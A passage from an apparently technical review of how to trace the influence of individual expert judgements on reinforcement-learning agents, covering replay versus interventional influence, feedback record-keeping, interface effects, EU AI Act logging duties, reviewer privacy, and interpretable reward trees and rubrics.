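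Rege gives a different explanation of the reversal in the main text, but it does not fit the paper's own update rule. Rege claims that a zero reward on a poor lever pushes the agent towards the better one. Under the rule, a zero reward changes nothing, so removing it would have no effect. The proof in the appendix uses a rewarded pull, and its result holds.

### How large the gap is in practice

An agent that goes from a probability of 0.5 to 0.95 after one reward is learning unusually fast. Most training takes much smaller steps, and Rege proves that for the two-lever agent the gap between interventional influence and average replay influence is then of the order of the squared learning rate. Suppose p always stays between c and 1 − c, the learning rate η is constant and no higher than c/(1 − c), and n rounds remain after the judgement. If the investigator measures p itself, the gap is at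 most

n² η² / (16c³)

Halving the learning rate η cuts this limit to a quarter but only halves the replay influence, so for a fixed number of rounds and a small enough learning rate, replay is usually a good approximation. The conditions also exclude the reversal above, because c/(1 − c) is always below 1 and the reversal needs a learning rate above 1.

The guarantee weakens as the number of remaining rounds grows. With c at 0.1 and η at 0.01, the limit on the gap is 0.025 when two rounds remain, which is as large as the biggest replay influence the proof allows. With ten rounds left, it is 0.625. Developers who halve the learning rate tend to train for longer, and if they double the number of rounds, the limit does not change. The true gap may be far below the limit, but the theorem does not guarantee this in a long run.

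In more general settings, the gap depends on how much the removal alters the agent's later states, how much those states alter the data it collects, and how much the results of the possible futures differ. If any of these is negligible in a given round, that round adds almost nothing to the gap. This may be why *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that allowing for changes in later data barely improved its estimates over two consecutive rounds of PPO, which discourages large policy changes.

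Rege also describes a compromise in which the investigator lets the altered agent influence its data for the next few rounds, then draws the remaining data as the original agent would have. The error equals the total contribution of the rounds left out. A short window is therefore reasonable if a judgement's effect on the data fades quickly, but not if one early score sends the agent towards an option it would otherwise never try.

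Deep networks may add another difficulty, because they can learn poorly from data that another agent collected. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes experiments in which one agent played Atari games while a second, passive agent with the same architecture learned from the first agent's data. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one. Replay puts an altered agent in a similar position. If an investigator deletes a large share of the judgements and the replayed agent performs badly, some of the damage may come from learning on another agent's experience rather than from the missing judgements.

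### When the log is enough

The interventional effect can sometimes be calculated from logs after all. Rege's condition is that the agent affects later data only through its actions. Each step of training must then divide into three parts:

P(step) = P(situation | history) × π(action | situation) × P(feedback | situation, action, history)

The policy π may depend on what the agent has learned. The situation and the feedback may depend on anything that has visibly happened, but the agent's internal state may affect them only through those visible events.

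Removing a judgement then changes only π. To predict what the altered agent would have experienced, the investigator takes each logged future and multiplies its probability by the ratio

π(actions, altered agent) / π(actions, original agent)

The other two parts are the same for both agents and cancel out. In the two-lever example, the altered agent pulls lever 1 with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5, so futures that begin with lever 1 get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and those that begin with lever 0 get a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. Applying these weights to the replayed values of p gives an average of 0.29, the same average as letting the altered agent act again.

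The investigator must also know the agent's update rule and the probabilities it gave to its actions, and must be able to work out the measured quantity from the logged data. The original agent must also have had some chance of doing whatever the altered agent would do. In the A and B example it had no such chance, because after the expert's score it was certain to try B. No log therefore contains a second attempt at A that could be weighted. A little random exploration would have given the agent some chance of trying A again.

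Even when all the requirements hold, the logs have to cover many possible futures, and one training run provides only one. Long runs make the problem much worse because the ratios multiply. Suppose the original agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the altered agent would choose them with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The ratio at each decision is then 1.1 or 0.9. After 1,000 decisions, a few futures have enormous weights and most have almost none, so an investigator would need roughly 21,000 times as many logged runs to match the precision of unweighted data. Training the altered agent again would usually take less computation, provided a program supplies the feedback. A person who supplied the feedback would have to come back and judge behaviour they had never seen.

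### Experts who can see inside the agent

Rege does not discuss human experts, but the condition also applies to them if their judgements count as the feedback in the formula. An expert who sees only what the agent does can satisfy the condition, but one who also sees the agent's internal values, its confidence or a map of what its network attends to can violate it, because they might then give the same behaviour different judgements.

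Experts do not judge each action in isolation, and the condition does not require them to. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, the paper that introduced COACH, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. Depending on the group, the dog behaved badly, passably or well in the first two attempts. In every group, it behaved passably in the third. Participants rated the first step of that third attempt from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if passably and −10.8 if well.

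So the same step received praise or criticism depending on what came before it. This is compatible with the condition as long as the log includes the earlier attempts, since the feedback may depend on history. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer would need to "peer inside" the learner to base feedback on its exact policy, and that in practice trainers estimate the policy from the actions they see.

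The log needs to include everything the expert could see. Dallas and colleagues describe studies in which a robot's scripted gaze and apparent responsiveness led teachers to exaggerate their demonstrations or change their timing, even though the robot wasn't learning. A log of only arm movements and scores would leave out one of the causes of those scores.

The problem is harder when the expert can see the agent's internals. Suppose a reviewer of the simulated car sees a display of its confidence and marks a late stop as "bad" only when the reading is low. In ordinary training with a known update rule, the history determines the network's weights and therefore the reading, so the investigator cannot tell from the logs whether the reviewer reacted to the car's past driving or to the display. If an earlier judgement were removed, the car could have the same visible history but a different reading,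 and the logs would not show how the reviewer would respond. The second imaginary reviewer, who could see θ, created the same problem.

People do seem to respond when a robot tells them what it is uncertain about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people demonstrated a task to a real robot arm carrying a mug. When the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, such as distance from a laptop, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after people had watched the robot try the task made it worse by 0.016. Part of the improvement may come from the algorithm, which gave a feature more weight only when the robot had named it. The quality of the learned reward is also only indirect evidence of how people changed their demonstrations.

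Recording what the expert saw would help, but the investigator also needs to know how the expert would react to the readings that the altered agent would have produced. Developers could find out by randomly varying the display during some reviews, so that the same driving appears alongside different readings. Some judgements would then be based on false information, and the developers would have to decide whether to train on them.

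### What has to be fixed before anyone can claim an effect

Rege argues that a claim such as "the safety driver's intervention taught the car to brake at junctions" has no definite meaning until the person making it has chosen what to remove, what happens to later data, and what to measure.

One could remove a single press of the brake, every intervention by that driver, or only the negative reward attached to an intervention. The effect of a judgement also depends on when the expert gives it. In the A and B example, the expert's score for A determined the agent's choice because the agent had not yet discovered that B was worth 1. If the agent had already learned this by trying B, the same score would have made no difference. Rege therefore treats each occurrence of a judgement as a separate item, even if the expert gave an identical one earlier.

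An investigator can hold the later data fixed, let the altered agent collect new data, or let it do so only for a limited time. Studies differ in which option they use. For example, *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) replays a driving agent's log exactly, and notes that this does not model how retraining would change exploration or a teacher's interventions.

The answer can depend on what an investigator measures, even when everything else stays the same. In the A and B example, the final choice is still B after replay without the expert's score, but B's lead over A falls from 2 to 0.5. An investigator would report a substantial replay effect if they measured the lead, but none if they measured the choice.

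In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) independently arrived at a similar set of choices for models that learn from fixed datasets. They trained a simple image classifier for which they could calculate influence accurately, then varied the measured behaviour, the change to the training item and the assumed retraining process one at a time. Changing any of the three could alter the ranking of the most influential items. Two methods can therefore produce different rankings without either being wrong.

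The choice of measure also had a large effect in a language model that Li and colleagues trained on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with mismatched explanations. They scored how well each method identified the corrupted examples, with 1 as a perfect score. For wrong answers, the scores were between 0.64 and 0.94 when the measure was the model's preference for an answer, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when it was how well the model predicted the explanation. For mismatched explanations, the explanation-based measure did better. Similarly, a reviewer's label could strongly influence whether a chatbot refuses a request but have almost no influence on how it words the refusal.

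Removing one judgement at a time can also miss the influence of experts who agree. If two experts had each scored A at −1 in round 1, deleting either score would have left A at −1, and the agent would still have turned to B. Each score would therefore have an interventional effect of zero, even though deleting both would have kept the agent on A.

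## What to record when an expert gives feedback

Some of the information that would link an expert to a decision is lost only because nobody stores it. When a reviewer prefers a clip of a car stopping early and remarks on a cyclist, developers could store the remark, the clips being compared and a list of the training updates that used the preference label. This record would not show what effect the judgement had, but without it, an investigator may not know which judgement to remove to test that effect.

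### A record for one judgement

The table below shows a minimal record for an invented judgement about the junction. The right-hand column gives a question each field would help answer later.

| Field | Entry | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Reviewer 17, driving instructor | Do instructors and engineers want different things from the car? |
| What they were shown | Two six-second clips from the front camera, no speed reading; "Which driving do you prefer?"; guidelines version 3 | Could the reviewer see the danger, and did the screen favour one answer? |
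| Alternatives | Clip A (early stop), clip B (late stop), "equal", "cannot compare"; software picked the pair because its reward models disagreed | What did the reviewer reject, and why did this comparison come up at all? |
| Judgement | A preferred to B | What did the algorithm receive? |
| Stated reason | "In B the cyclist had to swerve" | Was this about safety or comfort? |
| Part of the situation | Clip B, 3.0 to 3.8 seconds, box around the cyclist | Does the judgement bear on a later near miss with a cyclist? |
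| Model version | Policy 212 drove both clips; reward models version 14 picked the pair | What could the car already do? |
| Time | 9 March 2026, 10:42:07 | What had the reviewer already watched? |
| Updates that used it | Reward model versions 15 to 18; through them, policies 213 to 260 | Could this judgement have affected a particular decision? |

A code can identify the reviewer, as long as each person always has the same one. Without it, nobody can tell whether a 70–30 split comes from two groups with different views or from many reviewers being unsure. The guidelines reviewers were given also help explain disagreement. In the jailbreak test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the hidden context was whether labellers had been looking for helpfulness or harmlessness.

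Reviewers may also judge the same behaviour differently depending on the agent's earlier attempts, as the dog trainers in MacGlashan and colleagues' study did. Recording the model version and the time of each judgement lets an investigator reconstruct what the reviewer had seen by then.

The last field has to distinguish the judgement's direct use in fitting the reward model from its indirect use in training the policy. Developers can store the numbers of the labels used to fit each version of the reward model, and the version used for each policy update. The judgement came too late to affect a decision made by policy 212 but may have contributed to one made by policy 240, though the record doesn't show how much. Replaying training exactly, as D'BEAST does for a driving agent, also requires details such as the random seeds and the order of the data, which belong in the log of the whole training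 run.

### How the interface changes the answer

People can answer the question "Which driving do you prefer?" in different ways even when they agree about what the car should do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this with a delivery game. A vehicle on a grid loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths that began at the same place.

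Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination. On one path it drives three moves the wrong way and collects two coins, for a score of −1. On the other it drives three moves the right way, for a score of −3. The path with the coins has the higher *partial return*, which is the total reward within the clip. But it leaves the vehicle eight moves from its destination, so the vehicle can finish with at most 41 points, compared with 45 on the direct path. The path with the coins has a *regret* of 4, which is the number of points lost relative to the best possible play. The direct path has a regret of 0. Two people who want the vehicle to earn as many points as possible could choose different paths, one by comparing partial returns and the other by comparing regret. The usual Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people compare partial returns.

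In the largest experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but their choices moved significantly towards the statistic they saw. Developers could not normally build this display, because it requires the reward function they are trying to learn.

They can, however, train their labellers. In a study with ten people per group, teaching participants to compare either partial return or regret moved their choices in the intended direction. But the labels from people taught to use partial return produced worse reward functions than the control group's labels, so getting people to match the formula doesn't guarantee a better reward function. In a new game, the training on partial return still affected participants' choices but the training on regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret had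 tired them.

The wording of the question had smaller effects. Asking nine people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved their choices slightly but significantly towards partial return, compared with asking which path they preferred. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" shifted choices significantly towards regret, although the researchers had designed the question to favour a different statistic.

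These groups are too small to show how much any particular phrase matters. But since even the researchers couldn't reliably predict the effect of a question, developers should store the exact wording, everything on the screen and any training the labellers received. This doesn't have to take much space, because each record can contain a version number that points to a saved copy of the interface.

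### Advice that becomes part of the network

An expert's recorded reason for feedback is useful to an investigator even if it isn't used in training. Several methods also give the reason to the learning algorithm, which raises the question of whether it can still be identified in the trained agent.

*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) describes an early system in which a person watched a Q-learning agent and could offer advice at any time, written as instructions in a simple programming language. The system inserted these instructions directly into the neural network that estimated the value of actions. Good advice significantly increased the agent's reward, and it helped at any stage of training.

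When the advice first enters the network, an investigator can read the instruction and find what it added. Later learning refines these additions, which helps if the advice was imperfect, but the recorded instruction may then no longer describe what the network does.

A later method from the same research group keeps each rule separate from what the agent has learned. Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, trained simulated footballers with rules about when to pass or shoot. After every 25 games, the agent relearned its Q-values by minimising

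model size + C × data misfit + μ × advice misfit

where C and μ set the importance of fitting the data and following the advice. At the junction, a traffic engineer's rule might require the value of braking to exceed that of accelerating by at least 1 whenever the view is blocked. If the learned values differ by only 0.4 in such a situation, they fall short of the advice by 0.6. An investigator can check every rule in this way and find out which ones the data have overridden.

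A small misfit would not prove that the car learned to brake from the engineer's rule, because it might have learned the same thing from the data. In Torrey and colleagues' test, agents given a rule about when to shoot scored more often than agents without it for about the first 1,750 training games. After that, the two groups did about equally well.

### Marking what matters in an image

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced EXPAND, a method in which a person labels an action good or bad and draws boxes around the relevant parts of the image. An observer at the junction might press "good" as the car brakes and draw a box around the cyclist. The software makes several copies of the image, blurs everything outside the box by different amounts, and trains the agent on the copies with the same label. It also penalises the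 agent if its Q-values change when the background is blurred. If braking is worth 6 in the original image and 4 in a blurred copy, training pushes the two values closer together.

The researchers tested EXPAND on a taxi game and four Atari games, mostly with simulated trainers. In the taxi game and Pong, it reached near-optimal play with about 35 percent less experience and feedback than methods that used only the good/bad labels. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same method without boxes.

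EXPAND is meant to speed up learning and to train the agent to depend on what the person marked. An investigator could test whether the agent does so by blurring everything except the cyclist and checking whether the car still brakes. The published comparisons measure scores and learning speed, so they don't establish that trained agents would pass this test. Even a car that passed might have learned to watch cyclists from its own collisions rather than from the feedback. If developers keep the feedback store after training, it will still contain the boxes, along with the label and the image.

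The interface also affects what these boxes mean. In the driving game *Enduro*, software highlights the cars and lanes, and the trainer removes the irrelevant boxes or adds others. The trainer may leave a box in place out of agreement or inattention, so the record should distinguish it from one that the trainer drew. The software also applies each press to the frames shown 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier, so the record needs both the time of the press and the frames that received the label.

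### Marking the moments behind a preference

*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) lets the reviewer mark the time steps that mattered, whereas an ordinary preference label covers a whole clip. Each record contains the two clips, the preference, and a list of ones and zeros for each clip showing which steps the reviewer marked. While fitting the reward model, the algorithm measures how much small changes at each step would alter the predicted reward. It then adds a penalty if the steps with the largest effect are not the ones the reviewer marked.

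The marks show when something important happened but not what it was. If the car jerks in the same half-second that the cyclist swerves, the mark is the same whichever event mattered to the expert. The marks also don't show whether the moment counted for or against the clip. Sensitivity is an imperfect measure of importance too. A reward model that gives a fixed −100 for any collision may barely respond to small changes in a collision clip, even though the penalty decides the comparison.

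Karalus tested the method on three simulated robots, with up to 700 comparisons from a simulated teacher. When the teacher made no mistakes, the marks clearly sped up learning only for Hopper, a one-legged robot. For the other two, the average was higher with the marks, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The marks also helped significantly in several tests with error-prone teachers. The agents eventually reached the same reward with or without the marks. These results are evidence that the marks speed up learning, but they don't show whether the finished reward model still responds most to the marked moments.

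### Corrections that give a direction

An instructor who says "more to the left" tells the agent how to improve but not why. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for robots that trains a separate network on corrections of this kind. The network takes a situation and a proposed action and predicts a small adjustment. The software applies the adjustment, gets another from the network, and repeats until the changes are negligible or it reaches a limit. The instructor supplies only the direction, and the developers choose the size of each step in training, so a record needs to include both the direction and the step size.

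In one use, the network guides the agent's exploration in every second episode, and the developers later switch it off. In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 corrections reduced the training needed by about a third. The same gain took five times as many judgements with good/bad labels. Once the network is off, the corrections affect the agent only through the experience they led it to collect, so no part of the policy corresponds to a correction such as "more to the left".

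The network can also stay attached to a finished policy and adjust its actions. An investigator can then compare each action before and after the adjustment to see whether the corrections changed it. For example, Schiavi and colleagues used about 500 corrections to make a simulated four-legged robot pass obstacles on a chosen side. The robot did so 96 percent of the time, up from 48 percent, and reached its goal about as often as before. If the original policy would have turned right and the adjusted robot turns left, the corrections changed its action at that step. But the network merges all 500 corrections, so the comparison does not show which one was responsible.

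This arrangement suits small changes. When the researchers moved the robot to a very different environment and let the network change its direction by up to 180 degrees, the success rate fell from 68 to 61 percent and collisions rose from 4 to 21 percent.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act includes record-keeping duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Article 10 covers how developers manage training data, including annotation and labelling. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation that describes the data's origin and the labelling procedures. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*,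 the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The logs described in Article 12 cover the system's operation, so a hiring system's log might show that it ranked a candidate low on a certain day, but not which recruiter's comparisons had taught it to do so. The documentation duties do cover labelling, but developers can meet them by describing the procedure, without keeping a separate record for each label. Developers who want to trace decisions to individual experts will therefore probably have to keep more records than the Act requires.

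### What the record costs

Software can fill in most of the fields, and the list of updates takes little space. If 10,000 labels each contribute to four versions of the reward model, the list has 40,000 entries. The clips take more storage, but the main expense is the time experts spend giving reasons.

In a small trial by Guan and colleagues, people training an agent to play *Enduro* gave an average of 2,405 plain labels in 30 minutes, or 2,026 labels with boxes. The researchers conclude that the boxes add little work. But both figures exceed one label per second, probably in large part because of the automatic tracking and the rule that spreads each press over earlier frames. Writing a sentence would take much longer. Karalus acknowledges that marking time steps requires more mental effort, but argues that faster learning may compensate by reducing the number of judgements needed. This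 has not been tested with people, since the experiments used only a simulated teacher. Schiavi and colleagues gave 500 corrections themselves in under 40 minutes, by choosing between "already optimal", clockwise and counterclockwise.

Developers could ask experts to write reasons for only some of their labels. If a reason takes 20 seconds, collecting one for each of 10,000 labels would take about 56 hours, and collecting one for every tenth label would take less than 6. Developers could prioritise comparisons where reviewers disagree or someone could get hurt. However, an investigator may later need the reason for a label that was recorded without one.

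### Protecting the people who judge

A detailed record can expose the person who gave the feedback. An employer could use it to monitor how fast a reviewer works, and a company facing a lawsuit could try to shift blame onto a reviewer. Replacing names with codes helps, but a recorded job title can still identify someone if, for example, only one driving instructor worked on the project. Reviewers' written reasons can also reveal their health, politics or past experiences.

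Developers can reduce the risk by storing the key to the codes separately, limiting who can see it, and using broad job categories. They can also agree in advance on what would justify identifying someone. Most investigations don't need a name. For example, to find out whether instructors taught the car to stop early, investigators only need to know which labels came from instructors. Paying or crediting contributors requires a link to real people, so those who want credit may have to accept less privacy.

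Deleting a reviewer's details but keeping their label in the training set also prevents an investigator from telling whose judgement the label was, although they can still estimate its effect.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Reviewer 17 may have preferred clip A because it looked smoother and thought of the cyclist only when the form required a reason. People also sometimes choose strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators who believed they were training a system overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they wanted it to have. The field should therefore be called "stated reason", since it records what the reviewer said and is only indirect evidence of what caused the choice.

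Faster learning doesn't show that the reasons were genuine either. In Karalus's simulations, the preferences came from the environment's true reward, and the marked steps came from an analysis of a separate, trained policy. The marks helped in some tests even though they had not caused the preferences. An explanation can evidently contain useful information about the task without being the reason for the judgement.

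Developers can test some stated reasons by changing the clips. In a simulator, they could remove the cyclist, leave the car's movements unchanged, and show the new pair to other reviewers. If 80 percent prefer clip A with the cyclist and 78 percent still prefer it without, concern for the cyclist can't explain most of those choices, even if reviewers give it as their reason. If the figure falls to 50 percent, the cyclist probably mattered to reviewers in general. Reviewer 17 might still have been an exception, and would be hard to test because they have already seen the original clips.

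## Reward functions and rules that experts can read and trace

Even with a complete record of an expert's judgement, an investigator can trace its influence only as far as the reward model that used it. That model is usually a neural network, so an investigator who finds that it gives late braking a low score can't read the reason from its weights. Some researchers have replaced the network with a reward function that people can read. Others keep expert rules outside the learned weights.

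### Building a reward tree

A reward tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about one moment of behaviour, such as whether the car is within 1.5 metres of a cyclist. The answers lead to one of the tree's endpoints, called leaves. Each leaf holds a single number, the reward for every moment that ends up there. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a way to learn these trees from preference labels, and *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refined it into the four steps below.

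First, the algorithm estimates a return for each trajectory by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the labels, without using the states or actions in the trajectory. Trajectories that win more comparisons get higher returns. Suppose reviewers have compared three runs of the car, each ten steps long, and the fit gives the runs returns of 20, 10 and 0.

Next, it divides these returns among the leaves. The algorithm doesn't know which moments the reviewers liked, so it spreads each return evenly over the steps of its trajectory. A leaf's reward is the average over all the steps that fall in it:

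r_l = Σ (g_i / T_i) × (n_il / n_l)

Here g_i is the estimated return of trajectory i, T_i is its length, n_il is the number of steps it spends in leaf l, and n_l is the total number of steps all trajectories spend there. In the example, the estimated return per step is 2 for run 1, 1 for run 2 and 0 for run 3. Suppose run 3 spends four steps within 1.5 metres of a cyclist, run 2 spends one and run 1 spends none. The reward for the "near a cyclist" leaf is then (4 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 0.2, and the reward for the other leaf is (10 × 2 + 9 × 1 + 6 × 0) / 25 = 1.16.

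The third step is to grow the tree. It starts as a single leaf, which gives every moment a reward of 1 and every run a total of 10, so it can't predict any of the reviewers' choices. The algorithm tries every feature and every threshold between observed values, then adds the question that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences. The question about cyclists gives the three runs totals of 11.6, 10.64 and 7.76, which puts them in the right order. The original method instead chose questions that reduced the variance of the rewards within each leaf, which is faster but less directly related to the labels.

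Finally, the algorithm prunes the tree by removing questions one at a time, and keeps the version that best balances wrong predictions against the number of leaves.

These steps repeat as the agent learns. Each new trajectory is compared with earlier ones, the algorithm regrows the tree from scratch, and the agent trains on the new tree.

### Flying a simulated jet

Bewley and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in a simple flight simulator. In Follow, the agent turns its jet to fly in formation with another. In Chase, it pursues an erratic jet without dropping below a safe altitude, and in Land it approaches a runway. Each run used 1,000 preferences over 200 trajectories, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times. The finished trees had about 20 leaves.

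They measured success by a regret ratio. An agent scores 0 if it does as well as one trained directly on the true reward, and 1 if it does as badly as one that acts at random. The table gives the median over the ten repeats.

| Task | Neural network | Tree grown to predict preferences | Tree grown to reduce variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
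| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

A negative figure means the agent did better than one trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave it more guidance along the way. The trees lowered performance somewhat on every task, most of all on Follow. This may be because the true reward for Follow is a linear function of quantities such as distance. A tree gives the same reward to everything in a leaf, so it can only approximate a slope in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes more complicated, but say this needs further testing. They also argue that some users may accept slightly worse performance in return for a reward function they can read.

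A program, rather than a pilot, supplied the preferences by comparing trajectories under a reward formula that the researchers had written. They argue that a known formula lets them measure how much of it the tree recovers, which would be impossible with a pilot's unspoken standards. When they made the program less reliable, performance didn't drop much until about 20 percent of the labels were wrong. It also held up with a quarter of the data. But random mistakes are easier to average out than consistent differences between pilots, so these tests provide little evidence of how a tree would perform if trained on experts who disagree.

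Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, report the same regret figures and argue for using the method with pilots, who can often recognise good flying but can't explain what makes it good. They propose growing a separate tree for each expert and comparing the trees to find biases and inconsistencies. Each tree would have fewer labels to learn from, though.

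### From a leaf back to the labels

A tree helps with tracing because every leaf reward is an average over a known list of steps. The researchers demonstrated this on the best of their ten Chase trees, which had 17 leaves. The program's formula subtracted 100 for every step below an altitude of 50, and the tree contained a question with exactly that threshold. Agents trained with this tree went below 50 in only 8 of 500 flights.

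An investigator who wants to know why low flying gets such a low reward can look up the low-altitude leaf. It contains 30 timesteps from four trajectories, and its reward is the weighted average of their estimated returns. The investigator can then search the labels for comparisons between a trajectory that visited this leaf and one that visited the neighbouring leaf just above the threshold. In all 49 such comparisons, the program preferred the trajectory that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. If pilots had supplied the labels, the investigator could also read their stated reasons. Pilots' labels would be less likely to be this consistent, since the program made no mistakes and the penalty for low flying was enormous.

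The same tree had a faulty leaf that gave a high reward for being far from the other jet. That leaf contained a single timestep, from trajectory 77, which was the eighth best flight in the dataset by the true reward. Because the algorithm spreads a trajectory's return evenly across its timesteps, one poor moment in a good flight received as much credit as the rest, and the leaf had no data from other flights to average it out. A neural network could contain a similar mistake, but it would be harder to trace to one second of one flight.

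Readers can also see what the tree is missing. The formula's ideal distance from the other jet was 20, but the lowest distance in any of the tree's questions was 43.3. The researchers suggest that the labels contained too few comparisons to identify the ideal distance. A pilot who noticed this gap could provide more comparisons.

This arithmetic doesn't give the effect of a single label. The estimated returns are computed from all the labels together, so deleting one can shift several of them and can also change the questions in the tree. To find the replay effect on the reward, an investigator can delete the label and regrow the tree. This should be quick, because a run of 200 episodes, with the tree regrown after each, took an hour at most. Finding the interventional effect still requires retraining the agent.

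### Trees grown from people's labels

People did provide the labels in some of the earlier experiments. Bewley and Lecue collected preferences from 62 participants on four simpler tasks, using recordings of an already trained agent. The resulting agents did nearly as well as those trained on a program's labels on two of the tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed on the other two.

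In one failure, a simulated car that had to drive to a goal sometimes reached it and sometimes made no attempt. The cause was visible in the tree, where the first two questions sensibly rewarded being near the goal but later ones penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line. In the recordings, the car always began facing right and reached the goal more easily when the goal was also to the right, so most successful runs went straight ahead. The tree had rewarded something that accompanied success rather than success itself, a mistake known as causal confusion.

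Perhaps no participant thought that the car should stay in the corridor. An investigator could trace the penalty to particular trajectories and labels and still be wrong about what those people wanted. Spreading returns evenly makes this mistake more likely. Marking the moments that mattered, as in Karalus's experiments, could help avoid it.

The timing of labels also mattered. In another experiment, one person gave feedback while an agent learned to land the spacecraft. When all the feedback came during the first 100 episodes, the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. When the researchers spread the same number of labels over more of the training, the new tree penalised descending too fast, and the landings became gentler. Each tree would have accurately recorded some of the person's preferences, but the first lacked their reaction to crashes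 that happened after they had stopped giving feedback.

### Somebody has to choose the features

A tree can use only the features it is given. For the aircraft trees, the researchers worked with aerospace engineers to draw up a list of 30, including distance, altitude and roll. If the car's list leaves out distance to the nearest cyclist, labels about cyclists will instead affect the reward for whichever listed feature correlates with being near one.

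Bewley and colleagues reply that they chose features broad enough for all three tasks and avoided tailoring them to any one. The program's formulas used only some of the 30 features, so the algorithm still had to find the relevant ones. That is fair, but every feature the formulas used was on the list, and nobody can guarantee that a list will include everything a pilot cares about.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) makes the choice of features more systematic. The designer lists the aims of a task and keeps asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then finds something measurable for each aim. An algorithm uses a map of cause and effect to select the cheapest set of measurements that accounts for the rest. Finally, an expert compares hypothetical outcomes to set the weights of a linear reward. For a car, the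 expert might choose between a trip that is two minutes faster and one with gentler braking.

Each answer rules out the weights that disagree with it, so an investigator can list the comparisons that determined a weight. The paper presents the theory without an experiment, and the procedure seems fragile because one wrong answer from the expert can permanently exclude the right weights. The measurements can also be poorly chosen. One of the paper's examples measures collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, which could miss a car gently brushing against a cyclist.

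Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, avoid hand-chosen features. They object that the earlier trees can't scale to images, where a question about a single pixel would be useless. In their *differentiable decision tree*, each question is a small calculation on the whole input x that sends it left with probability

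1 / (1 + exp(−β(w·x + b)))

where w and b are learned and β controls how decisive the question is. Since every part of the tree changes smoothly, the usual training method for neural networks can fit all of it to the preference labels at once.

Their clearest example is CartPole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright without leaving its track. A program ranked trajectories higher if they did both, but in the training data the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the edge. The resulting tree had three questions, mostly about the pole's angle, and no clear boundary for the cart's position. Agents trained on it lasted the full 200 steps from the usual starting point. When they started near the edge of the track, they scored about 8, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment* because it doesn't show up in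 ordinary performance. They could see the fault in the tree before training an agent. A neural reward model had the same fault, but they had to train and test an agent to find it.

With images, making the reward readable lowered agents' scores more. The tree can produce a reward by blending all its leaves according to their probabilities, or by using only the most likely leaf, which lets a person follow the path to it. On the Atari game Breakout, agents trained on the best blended version scored 29.3, those trained on the best single-leaf version 16.6, and those trained on a neural network's reward 48.9 (averages of the middle half of the results). On Beam Rider, the scores were 94.9, 64.1 and 254.9. Deeper trees were also harder to interpret, even in a simple grid world made of handwritten digits.

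These trees are also harder to trace to labels. Training adjusts every question and leaf to fit all the labels together, so a leaf's reward is no longer the average over a list of steps. An investigator can read what the tree rewards but needs other methods, such as influence functions, to estimate which labels led to those rewards.

### Rubrics and named concepts

Language models need a different kind of readable reward, since a question about distance or altitude has no obvious counterpart in a paragraph of text. One approach is to use a rubric, a list of criteria like a teacher's marking scheme. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula:

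r(x, y) = w₁ s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K s(c_K, x, y)

Each response receives a weighted score on every criterion. Suppose a pharmacist writes "warns about the interaction with warfarin", worth 5 points, and an editor writes "stays under 200 words", worth 1. A short answer without the warning scores 1 out of 6, and a reader can see that it lost the other 5 points on the pharmacist's criterion. If the developers record who wrote each criterion, they can trace this part of the reward to specific experts.

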